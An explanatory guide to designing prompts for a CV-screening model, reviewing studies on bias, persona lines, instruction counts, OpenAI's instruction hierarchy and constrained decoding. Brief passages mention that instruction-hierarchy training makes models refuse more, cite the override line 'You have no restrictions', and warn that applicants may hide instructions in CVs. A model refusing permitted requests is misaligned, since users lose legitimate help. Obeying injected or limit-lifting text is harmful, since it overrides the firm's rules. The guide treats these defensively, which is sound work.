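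Step-by-step reasoning raised sensitivity here, although it improved accuracy in the regression by Zhang and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because longer reasoning may help with a mathematics problem while also giving a misleading remark more chances to affect the argument. A builder who adds a step-by-step instruction to improve accuracy could therefore make the system easier to mislead.

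Hindsight bias was the exception to the benefit of principles. In these pairs, one version revealed how a decision had turned out. When models had to state best practices themselves, they became no less sensitive to this information, and sometimes more so. Principles from the formal version worked best. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that a model that has read the outcome picks best practices that justify it. The firm therefore has good reason to write its principles before anyone sees an applicant, instead of asking the model to produce them from each CV.

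Bias sensitivity measures consistency, not accuracy, so a low figure doesn't show that the answers are right. The experiment also never gave the same rule with and without its reason, so it supports stating principles but doesn't show that explanations improve them. A short reason costs little where it settles how to read the rule:

> Experience from another industry counts if the CV describes the same tasks, because job titles differ between industries.

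The builder should also remove leading remarks from everything the model reads. A recruiter's note that "the whole team already likes this one" can influence the decision even if the system prompt is flawless. The firm can test this by running the same CVs with and without the note and counting how many answers change.

### Assigning a persona

Builders probably give the least thought to the opening line about a seasoned HR manager. Role lines lowered accuracy and consistency in the regression, and some personas made models follow formatting requirements less reliably in the experiments by Dong and colleagues. The unbiased engineer persona did somewhat better, but that line also included a warning about biased statements.

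Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, examined what such lines change inside a model. A model processes text through a stack of layers, each producing a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Usama and Chang ran 17 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 100 general questions under 20 system prompts and without one, then compared the activations.

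For one layer and one question, let $X$ be the table of activations without the system prompt, with a row for each token, and $Y$ the table with it. After centring each column on zero, they computed a similarity called centred kernel alignment:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA equals 1 if the two tables have the same internal geometry, even if one is rotated or rescaled, and approaches 0 if they have nothing in common. Usama and Chang counted a layer as altered if its average CKA fell below 0.95, and they call the share of altered layers the *penetration depth*. Comparisons under identical prompts gave about 0.997, so random noise would not produce a fall below 0.95.

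Across the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the average depth was 50.3% for persona prompts, 44.5% for format prompts and 26.2% for prompts that named a field of expertise. It was 7.3% for safety prompts, statistically indistinguishable from the 4.9% for near-empty prompts such as "You are an AI." The order was the same in the larger models. In Llama 3.1 70B, persona prompts altered 81.5% of layers and safety prompts 9.1%.

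The result for persona prompts may not apply to a prompt that makes the model an HR manager, because two of the four persona prompts also dictated a format. One was "You are an expert Python programmer. Only write code, no explanations", and the other required iambic pentameter. The expertise prompts, such as one that made the model a cardiologist, are more like the HR prompt, and their effect was about half as deep.

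To test whether the layers most altered by a prompt affect the output, Usama and Chang replaced the activations in the five most altered layers with those from a run without the prompt, then measured how much of the output was still code. In 16 of 17 models, this changed the output more than doing the same to the five least altered layers. The result is evidence that these layers affect the output's format, but the test used only coding questions and did not cover safety prompts.

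They also report that models whose layers changed more tended to give more varied answers, with a rank correlation of 0.761 between penetration depth and behavioural effect. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two quantities put the 17 models in exactly the same order. Each model's depth is averaged over all the prompts, and its behavioural effect is 1 minus the average word overlap between its answers under different prompts.

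The correlation compares models, so it doesn't show that a prompt that causes deeper changes has a larger effect within one model. Other differences between the models, such as their training, could produce both the deeper changes and the more varied answers. Six of the 17 models also belong to the Qwen family, so they aren't fully independent evidence. Word overlap is also a poor measure of what a builder wants from many instructions. Changing "yes" to "no" in a long answer barely affects the overlap but reverses the decision, while a new tone changes most of the words but perhaps not the substance. Depth and behavioural effect can also be only loosely connected. Only 4.2% of SmolLM2's layers changed, yet its behavioural effect was 0.493, compared with 0.683 for the model with the deepest changes.

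Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety prompts without acting on them deeply, which they offer as an explanation for why users can get around such prompts. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Their questions were general and gave the models little to refuse, so a small change may have been the correct response to a safety prompt. Their own derivation also shows that CKA is insensitive to small shifts, and they cite work in which refusal depended on a single direction in the activations. A small shift in that direction could change whether a model refuses while leaving CKA near 1.

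The same caution applies to Gupta and Tanwisuth's comparison of safety prompts with the line "You have no restrictions." Both changed the layers in almost the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.997, but CKA measures how much a layer changed, not in which direction. The researchers did find that the model behaved differently under refusal prompts and answer-directly prompts when requests were harmful.

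The persona results suggest deleting "seasoned HR manager" from the CV-screening prompt. The phrase gives the model no hiring rule and may bring in assumptions about how such managers decide. If the firm wants a certain tone in its letters to candidates, it can describe that tone in the instruction for writing them.

### Adding examples

An example can show where a boundary lies when a definition would be long. The most useful examples come in pairs that differ in one relevant fact, because a single typical case leaves the model to guess which of its features mattered. For a warehouse job that requires stock control:

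> A CV describes stock control in a hospital pharmacy: "yes". A CV gives the title "warehouse associate" but describes no stock control: "no".

The evidence on examples is weaker than the evidence on the other choices. Sovrano and colleagues left out remedies that rely on examples of particular biases because they considered them too specialised to serve as a general solution. In the regression, instructions for the model to recall its own examples belonged to the behaviour category, which lowered accuracy. However, that category also included other requests, and asking a model to recall examples is different from supplying good ones.

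Examples can fail when the model copies something incidental, such as their length, their industry or the proportion of "yes" answers. The builder can check for this by reversing the order of the examples and replacing them with others that illustrate the same rule. If many decisions change, the model is probably relying on features the builder didn't intend. The examples should also stay out of the test set, since success on a case that appears in the prompt proves very little.

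### How many instructions, and in what order

Each added line has a cost even if it is a good one. Suppose a model follows each instruction with probability $p$, and its failures are independent. The probability that it follows all $k$ is

$$P(\text{all } k) = p^k$$

With $p = 0.99$, this is 90% for ten instructions and 67% for forty. In practice $p$ also falls as the list grows. In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav asked five models for a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules covered matters such as length and the closing sentence, and the rest required or forbade particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 met every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. The other models also scored at or near zero with 80.

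If failures were independent, Sonnet 5's result at 10 rules would imply a probability $p$ of about 0.994 of following each rule, and a success rate of 77% at 40 rules. The actual rate at 40 rules was 23.8%, which implies a $p$ of about 0.965. The model therefore followed each rule less reliably as the number of rules grew, even though most of the added rules were easier.

When rules are harder, models start to fail with far fewer of them. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 rules, such as avoiding a letter of the alphabet or writing an exact number of paragraphs. GPT-5.5's rate of following every rule fell below 50% at seven rules and Claude 4.7 Opus's at six, while 12 of the models dropped below 50% at three or fewer. Few business prompts contain rules this awkward, so these figures are not a limit for ordinary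 instructions.

Averaged over all models, a response to eight rules met any given rule about 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time. Vasileva attributes the drop to nearly independent failures that accumulate, and found little sign that particular rules interfere with each other. But if failures were fully independent, a 41% rate per rule would give $0.41^8$, or less than 0.1%. The pooled figure is higher partly because it mixes strong and weak models, and partly because some failures share a cause. For example, a wrong sentence count breaks every rule that depends on it. A builder should therefore use the formula $p^n$ for $n$ rules with the per-rule success rate $p$ of the model in the product.

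Compliance with rules about structure fell about twice as fast as compliance with rules about words. Many failures were near misses, such as 48 words instead of 50, which a reader will easily overlook. Asking the model to plan before writing did not help, and letting it correct itself or try five times enabled it to follow only one or two more rules.

Vasileva excluded incompatible rules from the test. Anand and Chattaraj kept them in *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) because real prompts contain them. They gave each model up to 20 instructions, chosen at random from a pool of 22, and measured the average share it followed. All three models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. With 20 instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

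Part of this fall was unavoidable because fifteen pairs of instructions in the pool contradicted each other, and an average set of twenty instructions would contain about twelve of those pairs. In one response to eight instructions, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON, a structured data format, but this broke four other instructions, including one for a heading and one for all-lowercase text, and the response did not indicate any problem.

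Anand and Chattaraj then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list by grouping the instructions, merging overlapping ones and adding a note on which should take priority in a conflict. For lists of 8 to 20 instructions, this raised GPT-5-mini's rate of following instructions by 11 percentage points and Gemini's by 3.3, but made no reliable difference for Sonnet itself. A builder who uses this method should read the notes on conflicts, because the rewriting model determines which of the original instructions take priority.

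Some published limits are much higher. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models for business reports that included up to 500 specified keywords, and the best reached 68% accuracy at 500. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a vendor's rerun on 2026 models, claims a tenfold improvement within a year, so the 2025 figure is out of date. But including a keyword is about the simplest possible instruction, and a model can include most of the keywords while seldom including all of them. These results don't conflict with Eliav's, nor do they show that a model will follow all 150 of a firm's hiring rules.

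Findings differ on whether the order of instructions affects compliance. Vasileva shuffled the rules and found almost no relation between a rule's position and the model's success in following it. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that Claude, Gemini and Mixtral complied more with later constraints, but Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek did not. However, the curves for Claude and Gemini jump at the nineteenth position and drop abruptly at the twentieth, which looks more like an effect of the test prompts than a general pattern.

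When Anand and Chattaraj just sorted lists of twenty instructions by type, with format rules last, the weaker models' rates hardly changed, but Sonnet's fell from 63% to 50%. Order may matter more when instructions conflict, since the model then has to break one of them. Removing the conflict is safer than searching for an order that happens to work.

The CV instruction now has a conflict of its own. A candidate may lack one qualification and also have a licence without an expiry date, which calls for both "no" and "refer". The final version settles this:

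> Answer "yes" if the CV documents every qualification on the list below. Answer "no" if any is missing. If none is missing but a required licence has no expiry date, answer "refer". Experience from another industry counts if the CV describes the same tasks, because job titles differ between industries.

The two stock-control examples follow it. The new version is longer than the original, but every sentence settles a case that the original left to the model. Readers can also see more easily what the firm might have got wrong. If someone objects that a missing expiry date is a trivial reason for delay, the firm can change that sentence and test again.

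### Letting a program choose the words

A builder can also use an automatic prompt optimiser to search for good wording. The optimiser generates variants, runs them or estimates their results, keeps the best and repeats. DSPy, a framework for programming systems of model calls, includes several optimisers. One of them, GEPA, has a language model study failed runs and propose revisions. DSPy and GEPA both need the builder to supply a measure of success.

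Zhang and colleagues adapted an optimiser called SPRIG to their multilingual tests and published the scoring function. It first rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them up with fixed weights:

$$\text{score} = 0.5\,A + 0.25\,(1 - V) + 0.125\,C + 0.125\,(1 - L)$$

Here $A$ is average accuracy, $V$ is how much accuracy varies between languages, $C$ is consistency, and $L$ is how much answer length varies between languages. The weights are value judgements. If a prompt went from the worst to the best value of $L$, its accuracy could fall by a quarter of the full range and its score would stay the same. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other users may want different weights.

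The optimiser raised average accuracy from 52.1% to 62.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 37.6% to 41.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 61.4% to 69.8% for Gemma-3-12B. On some tasks, however, one measure improved while another worsened. On moral-judgement questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.0%, while its results varied less across languages. On mathematics, Llama's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 28.5%, but variation between languages also rose, and consistency fell from 2.7% to 1.1%.

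The search also relied on a small model that predicted each prompt's results, because running every candidate would have cost too much. The optimiser could therefore favour prompts whose predicted results were better than their actual ones. Accuracy and consistency on new questions improved early on, but the later steps overfitted to peculiarities of the search's own data. A builder needs test cases that the optimiser has never used.

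An optimised prompt may not suit a different model. Zhang and colleagues ranked the same prompts on five sizes of Qwen2.5. The rankings correlated at 0.69 between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, but at only 0.25 between the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter versions. A firm that changes its model will probably need to repeat the search for a good prompt.

For the CV screen, the scoring function has to put a price on each kind of error. With $R$ wrongful rejections and $A$ wrongful admissions, a simple version is

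$$\text{score} = -(w_R R + w_A A)$$

In the example of 200 applicants, the original prompt produces 20 wrongful rejections and 40 wrongful admissions, while the stricter one produces 40 and 20. Both score -60 with equal weights, so the optimiser has no basis for choosing between them. If a wrongful rejection counts double, the original scores -80 and the stricter prompt -100, and these scores are reversed if a wrongful admission counts double instead.

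The optimiser will find wording that suits whatever weights the scoring function uses, and those weights may not be visible in the finished prompt. If the firm labels its past hiring decisions as the correct answers, the search will favour prompts that reproduce those decisions, including any bias in them. A firm that optimises its prompts automatically should therefore review the scoring function and the labels as carefully as it would a handwritten hiring rule.

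## Placing an instruction in the system prompt or the user message

A builder can put the CV screen's rule about missing expiry dates in the system prompt, or have the application add it before the CV in each user message. Either way, the model receives the rule and the CV in a single sequence of tokens. Apart from any effect of order, the choice matters only if developers have trained the model to treat system and user messages differently.

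### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI sets out its instruction hierarchy in the Model Spec, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a reorganisation around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. The blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within both.

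| Level | What it contains | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's hard rules, which come only from the Model Spec | Nothing |
| System | Further rules from OpenAI | Root rules |
| Developer | The builder's standing instructions | Root and system rules |
| User | Users' requests, and OpenAI's defaults that a user can explicitly cancel | Any higher level, or a later request from the user |
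| Guideline | OpenAI's weak defaults | Any instruction, even an implied one |

Despite its name, a builder's system prompt ranks at the developer level, not the system level, in OpenAI's ordering of instructions. In OpenAI's examples, a hard rule overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be insulted for fun overrides a low-ranking default against abuse.

When two instructions have the same authority, the later one replaces the earlier one. The update applies this even to users who try to bind themselves with an earlier instruction. According to thezvi, a user who has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse can still get a lava cake by saying they are overriding that instruction. If they just ask for the cake, the model should check first.

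### Working through a conflict

Suppose the system prompt of the CV screen contains the rule that the model should answer "refer" when a licence has no expiry date. A recruiter submits the CV of a forklift driver whose licence has no expiry date. She adds that she has worked with him, that the licence is fine, and that the model should answer "yes".

None of OpenAI's hard rules concerns the dates on forklift licences, so the builder's rule, which covers exactly this case, applies. It outranks the recruiter's user-level message, so the model should answer "refer". She may well be right about the licence, but the firm has decided that a person should check it outside the screen.

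Suppose she asks instead for a short explanation in Polish. If the builder has left language and explanations open, the model should do as she asks. But if the system prompt allows only the words "yes", "no" and "refer", her request breaks that rule. The builder may have set the rule only so that a script could read the reply, and the model has to guess how much it matters.

OpenAI wants its models to make such guesses sensibly. As Infobae reports, faithfulness in the updated document means understanding what the company, developers and users want, and using judgement where that understanding is incomplete. This helps with the Polish explanation, but the same latitude could lead a model to conclude that the builder would have accepted the recruiter's personal knowledge of the driver. The builder can settle both cases by stating what users may change:

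> Recruiters may ask for reasons, in any language, after the one-word answer. They may not change the rule on expiry dates.

The hierarchy does not resolve conflicts between the builder's own instructions. Two conflicting sentences in one system prompt have equal authority, and under OpenAI's rule the later one takes precedence, even if the builder cares more about the earlier one.

### How models learn the order

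*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to teach a model this order. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models to prioritise system instructions. This kind of fine-tuning uses conversations in which the messages conflict and the target answer follows the higher-ranking one. In 2025, Wu and colleagues instead built the priority into how the model encodes its input, so that an instruction's rank does not depend only on a marker at the start of the message.

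Balp-Straffon and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on examples often learn superficial shortcuts instead of a real separation between roles. For example, because the system message normally comes first, a model could score well in training by favouring whatever comes first. It would then fail when an application arranges its messages differently.

These methods also tend to make models refuse more often, much as refusal prompts did in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments, so a model may turn down requests the builder would have allowed.

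### How well the order holds

The behaviour of OpenAI's models still differs from the Model Spec after the update, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In tests of other models, *Control Illusion*, by Geng and colleagues, found that they often failed to follow system instructions when other instructions conflicted with them. Balp-Straffon and colleagues have since measured the effect of an instruction's position more directly.

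The researchers wrote 41 pairs of instructions that no response can satisfy together, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain prose. A program checked which of the two each response followed. The pairs covered output language, formatting, choice of words, tone, sentence patterns and required content. Each pair was tested both ways, for example with JSON in the system message and prose in the user message, and then the reverse, so that an easy instruction could not favour one position. With 50 tasks and 25 combinations of wording style, plus control conditions, this came to 114,800 prompts per model.

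In one control, eight models received a single instruction in either the system message or the user message, with no conflicting instruction. Every model followed it at least 94% of the time in either position, so position hardly matters for simple, uncontested instructions. When the two messages conflicted, the share of responses that followed only the system message ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the most compliant model.

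A low share does not prove that a model disregards the role of the system message, because it might simply prefer whichever instruction comes last. So the researchers also put both instructions in the user message and measured how often the model followed the first. Subtracting this rate from the rate for the system message gives what they call the System Authority Delta:

$$\text{SAD} = P(\text{follows system message}) - P(\text{follows first instruction, both in user message})$$

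If a model follows the first of two user instructions 40% of the time, and the same instruction 60% of the time when it comes from the system message, its SAD is 0.20.

| Model | SAD |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | -0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | -0.15 |
| A second Llama model | -0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | -0.29 |

In the last three models, moving an instruction into the system message made it weaker. Builders who have to use such a model might do better to have the application insert the instruction at the start of each user message. Position made almost no difference in Gemma-3-27B, probably because its chat template has no separate system role and joins the system text to the user's message. Builders can check the template for this before running any tests. Within the Gemma 4 family, the effect of the system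 message grew with model size, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

Compliance also depended heavily on the instructions themselves. For Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier could predict which of two conflicting instructions the model would follow, using only the pair of instructions, the position of each, and the style of each message. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes, was 80%. A builder who tests a model with rules about bullet points therefore learns little about how it will treat a rule about licences.

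Stressing the system message's authority helped some models. It raised compliance by 0.27 over plain wording in gpt-oss-20b but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Emphasis apparently works by strengthening a tendency that training has already created, so it cannot replace the training.

All of those trials contained a real conflict, so the experiment did not measure whether the emphatic wording also made gpt-oss-20b refuse compatible requests, such as a request for an explanation in Polish when the builder has not specified a language. A builder who adds emphasis should test both conflicting and compatible requests.

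How much this matters in practice depends on how often users contradict the builder. If 3% of 1,000 screening requests do so (an invented figure), a model that follows the system message in 96% of conflicts will break the builder's rule about once, while one that follows it in 10% will break it 27 times. All eight models have open weights, and the conflicts were mostly about form and style in a single exchange, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial models, long conversations, or rules that users have a strong motive to get around.

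### The same fact about a user in two positions

Position could also affect a model's answers when no instructions conflict. Many applications give the model facts about the user, taken from a profile or earlier conversations. The application can put such a fact in the system prompt, or the user can mention it in a message. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the placement changes how models describe groups of people and set priorities.

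They used six commercial models from 2024, one larger and one smaller from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The facts were 50 demographic descriptors, mostly from the categories that European data protection law specially protects: ethnicity, political opinion, religion, trade union membership, health, and sex life or orientation. They also included several descriptors of gender. In one condition, the system prompt identified the user as, for instance, a socialist. In another, the user said so at the start of the user message. Two further conditions hinted at the identity through tastes, habits and values, and a control condition left it out.

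In the first experiment, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 audiences, which makes 2,500 descriptions per model and condition. A separate program scored how negative each description was. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score when the model describes group $j$ to audience $i$. The bias for group $j$ is the gap between the audience that received the most negative description and the one that received the least negative:

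$$B_j = \max_i s_{ij} - \min_i s_{ij}$$

Averaging over the $n = 50$ described groups gives the bias of a condition, and subtracting one condition from the other gives the effect that the researchers attribute to position:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} B_j \qquad\qquad \Delta\text{Bias} = \text{Bias}_{\text{system}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{user}}$$

In an invented example, a model's description of centrists scores 0.2 for a liberal audience, 0.3 for a conservative one and 0.8 for a socialist one, so $B_j$ is 0.6 for centrists. If $B_j$ is 0.2 for union leaders, the only other group, the bias of the condition is 0.4.

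When the prompts stated the identity outright, the differences were as follows.

| Provider | Smaller model | $\Delta$Bias | Larger model | $\Delta$Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | -0.003 | GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |

In five of the six models, descriptions varied more between audiences when the identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user message, and for each provider the difference was greater in the larger model. Hints had a weaker effect. The difference was 0.166 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.042 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and slightly negative for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B.

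In one example, when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who claim to be moderate but help to preserve an exploitative economic order. When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists lack the courage to stand up for the nation. When the same identities were given in the user message instead, both users got a neutral paragraph about people who draw on ideas from left and right.

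The range depends only on the highest and lowest of 50 scores, so random variation inflates it. Even if a group's scores differed only through normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected range would be about 0.22. Subtracting one condition's range from the other's removes this inflation only if the noise is equal in both. A wider range also does not mean that descriptions became more negative on average, since some audiences may have received unusually flattering ones.

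### Rankings in forty scenarios

For the second experiment, which covered decisions, Neumann and colleagues wrote 40 scenarios in eight areas, including healthcare, disaster response and financial services. In each, the model ranked four cases by priority, for example four patients waiting for an organ. The identity again belonged to the user asking the question, so it should not have affected the ranking.

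To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's $\tau$, which looks at every pair of cases. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same case ahead and discordant if they disagree. With $n_c$ concordant and $n_d$ discordant pairs and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n_c + n_d}$$

The value of $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and -1 for opposite ones. The researchers used a version that also allows for ties. In the organ scenario, with a user identified as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the identity was in the system prompt and A, B, C, D when it was in the user message. Four cases make six pairs, and only the pair B and C changed order, so $\tau = (5 - 1)/6 \approx 0.67$. In the system prompt condition, the model also imitated Black American speech in its reasoning, although the user had done nothing to invite it.

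Stating an identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the control than stating it in the user message, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku. With hints, the user message had the greater effect in the larger models. The average $\tau$ between the two positions was below 1 for every model. That alone is weak evidence that position has an effect, because almost any change of wording can reorder two close cases. A fairer comparison would be with the average $\tau$ between paraphrases in the same position.

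The results for rankings are less consistent than those for descriptions. They also don't directly show how a CV screen would treat applicants, because the demographic facts were about the person using the system, not the people it was ranking.

### What the wording does to the conclusion

The two conditions differed in content as well as position. The system prompt identified the user and told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". The user message contained only the identity, alongside a neutral system prompt about being a helpful assistant. The conditions with hints had the same imbalance, and Neumann and colleagues do not mention it among their limitations.

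Write $B(\text{position}, \text{sentence})$ for the bias in a given position, with or without the extra sentence. What the experiment measured then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta\text{Bias} = \underbrace{B(\text{sys}, \text{without}) - B(\text{user}, \text{without})}_{\text{effect of position}} + \underbrace{B(\text{sys}, \text{with}) - B(\text{sys}, \text{without})}_{\text{effect of the sentence}}$$

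The experiment measures only the combined effect of position and the sentence, so the 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could come from either one alone or from both. The near-zero result for GPT-4o mini could reflect two effects that cancel out.

The sentence plausibly explains much of the result. A model told to stay true to a socialist's identity would fairly naturally give a hostile account of centrists. Some models, mainly smaller ones, went further and responded as though they had the identity themselves, for instance as someone living with a chronic condition. The pattern by size also fits this explanation, since larger models are usually better at following instructions.

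According to Infobae, the updated Model Spec lets developers and users explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks a person wants to hear. thezvi quotes an example in which a user who once called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision and should get the ordinary, balanced answer. By this standard, the sentence in the system prompt comes close to an explicit request for a slanted answer, while the bare statement in the user message contains no such request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may therefore have answered differently because it was following an instruction, not because it is especially sensitive to where the text is placed.

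*Position is Power* therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. In most of these 2024 models, a system prompt that named the user's identity and told the model to stay true to it produced more variation between audiences than a user's plain statement of that identity. This matters to builders because a product team could easily add such an instruction to personalise its product, and users would not normally see it. Isolating the effect of position would require testing the identity statement with and without the instruction, in both the system prompt and the user message, on current models.

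### Deciding what goes where

The hierarchy suggests putting an instruction in the system prompt if the builder would want it to override a user's request for the opposite. The request and the material for a particular case belong in the user message. This rule applies to the CV screen as follows.

| Content | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for "yes", "no" and "refer" | System prompt | Recruiters may not change them |
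| What recruiters may change | System prompt | Only the builder can give this permission |
| A recruiter's request about one applicant | User message | It applies once and ranks below the firm's rules |
| The CV | User message, labelled as the applicant's document | It is evidence and has no authority |

The recruiter's text and the applicant's CV are both in the user message, so a label on the CV separates them. Thezvi notes that the updated Model Spec counts manipulation by third parties as a separate risk. This would include applicants who hide instructions in their CVs. A label makes the distinction clear but cannot guarantee that the model will act on it.

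The builder should include a fact about the user only if the task requires it, and should say which part of the answer it affects. "The recruiter reads Polish, so give reasons in Polish" is safer than telling the model to adapt to a Polish user, which leaves open what else in the answer should change. Infobae describes a similar approach in the Model Spec. When a person is comparing job offers, the model may use a preference they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it.

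Because models differ so much, the builder should also test the chosen position. The test runs the same sentence in the system prompt and then in the user message, with requests that contradict it and others that only seem to. Following the rule in 96% of conflicts may be good enough if the rule sets the length of an explanation. Neither position is safe enough for a rule that an agent must never break, such as a ban on deleting applicants' records, so the builder should enforce that rule in code.

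## Enforcing a choice in code instead of words

A developer can use the system prompt to tell a model not to delete applicants' records, but this works only if the model follows the instruction. If the application instead gives the model no way to delete anything, the model cannot delete the records, whatever text it produces.

Ordinary code can also limit the answers a model can give, select the text it reads, set how the software picks tokens, choose which model to call, and check the finished reply. Code enforces these choices more firmly than an instruction does, even when the choice is a bad one.

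### How constrained decoding works

In the one-word CV screen, a script discarded malformed replies after the model had written them. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing them. The builder describes the permitted output, often with a JSON schema, which lists the fields of a form and the values each field may take. The software then repeats four steps until the form is complete.

1. It takes the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens.
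2. It sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks a token and adds it to the text.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the blocking and rescaling as

$$p_C(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[y_t \text{ is allowed}]}{Z_t}$$

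where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the output so far, $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, and $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

Suppose the firm asks whether an applicant meets a requirement, and the model would answer "unclear" 70% of the time, "yes" 18% and "no" 12%. (The figures are invented, and each answer counts as one token.) If the form allows only "yes" and "no", then $Z = 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30$, and the probabilities become $0.18/0.30 = 60\%$ for "yes" and $0.12/0.30 = 40\%$ for "no". At temperature 0, the software picks the most likely allowed answer, so the recruiter always sees a definite "yes", even though its probability was only 18% before the restriction.

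Adding "unclear" to the form fixes this. All three answers are then allowed, so $Z$ is 1 and the original proportions return. At temperature 0, the answer is always "unclear".

Temperatures in between give intermediate results, because the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ before rescaling. With the yes-or-no form and $T = 0.5$, the ratio of "yes" to "no" rises from 1.5 to $1.5^2 = 2.25$, and "yes" comes up 69% of the time. A setting that many builders copy from an example can therefore determine what happens to a doubtful applicant.

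The yes-or-no form at temperature 0 would also pass any test of consistency, since it gives the same answer on every run. *Beyond Keywords* (2025), a study of how models label ableist speech, found that some models were more consistent across runs with two labels than when they also had a third for uncertain or irrelevant cases. This consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that cannot label a case as uncertain has fewer ways to vary its answer.

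### When blocking helps and when it distorts

Nguyen and colleagues prove that blocking cannot lower the chance of sampling the correct answer if the form allows that answer and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. If $Y^*$ is the correct answer and $Z^*$ is the product of the $Z_t$ along its tokens, then

$$p_C(Y^*) = \frac{p(Y^*)}{Z^*} \geq p(Y^*)$$

because $Z^*$ is at most 1. If the applicant's CV does document the requirement, the yes-or-no form raises the chance of the correct "yes" from 18% to 60%. But if the CV leaves the matter open, "unclear" is correct, and its chance falls from 70% to zero. The proof covers only the first case, so the value of the form depends on how many CVs actually settle the question.

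A builder with access to token probabilities can check for distortion by recording $Z$, the share of probability that falls on allowed tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion grows as this share shrinks. A value of 0.30 may mean that the form lacks an option, or that the model would have opened with a phrase such as "Based on the CV". Reading a few unconstrained replies will show which.

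Answers of several tokens introduce another distortion. The software checks whether a token can still lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to produce one. The software may therefore accept an opening whose most probable continuations are all invalid, as *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains.

Suppose a model answers "Yes" and stops 20% of the time. It begins with "No" 40% of the time, but three quarters of those replies continue as "No evidence either way". If code restricts the reply to "Yes" or "No", the software chooses between them using their first-token probabilities of 20% and 40%, so it returns "No" two thirds of the time. Without the restriction, the model gives "Yes" as its complete reply twice as often as "No", at 20% against 10%.

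*Grammar-aligned decoding*, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims to keep valid outputs in the model's own proportions:

$$p_{\text{aligned}}(y) \propto p(y) \cdot \mathbf{1}[y \text{ is valid}]$$

In the example, this restores "Yes" to two thirds. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a starker case, in which a model assigns equal probability to all strings of five binary digits and the format accepts only 00000 and the 16 strings beginning with 1. Each valid string should have a probability of 1/17, but blocking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because half of all outputs start with 0 and can then continue in only one way. Exact sampling from the aligned distribution is impractical, so available methods approximate it.

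Grammar-aligned decoding would not restore the missing "unclear", because it only rescales the probabilities of answers that the form allows. The yes-or-no form already kept "yes" and "no" in their original ratio of 18 to 12, so they needed no rescaling.

### Whether formats harm reasoning

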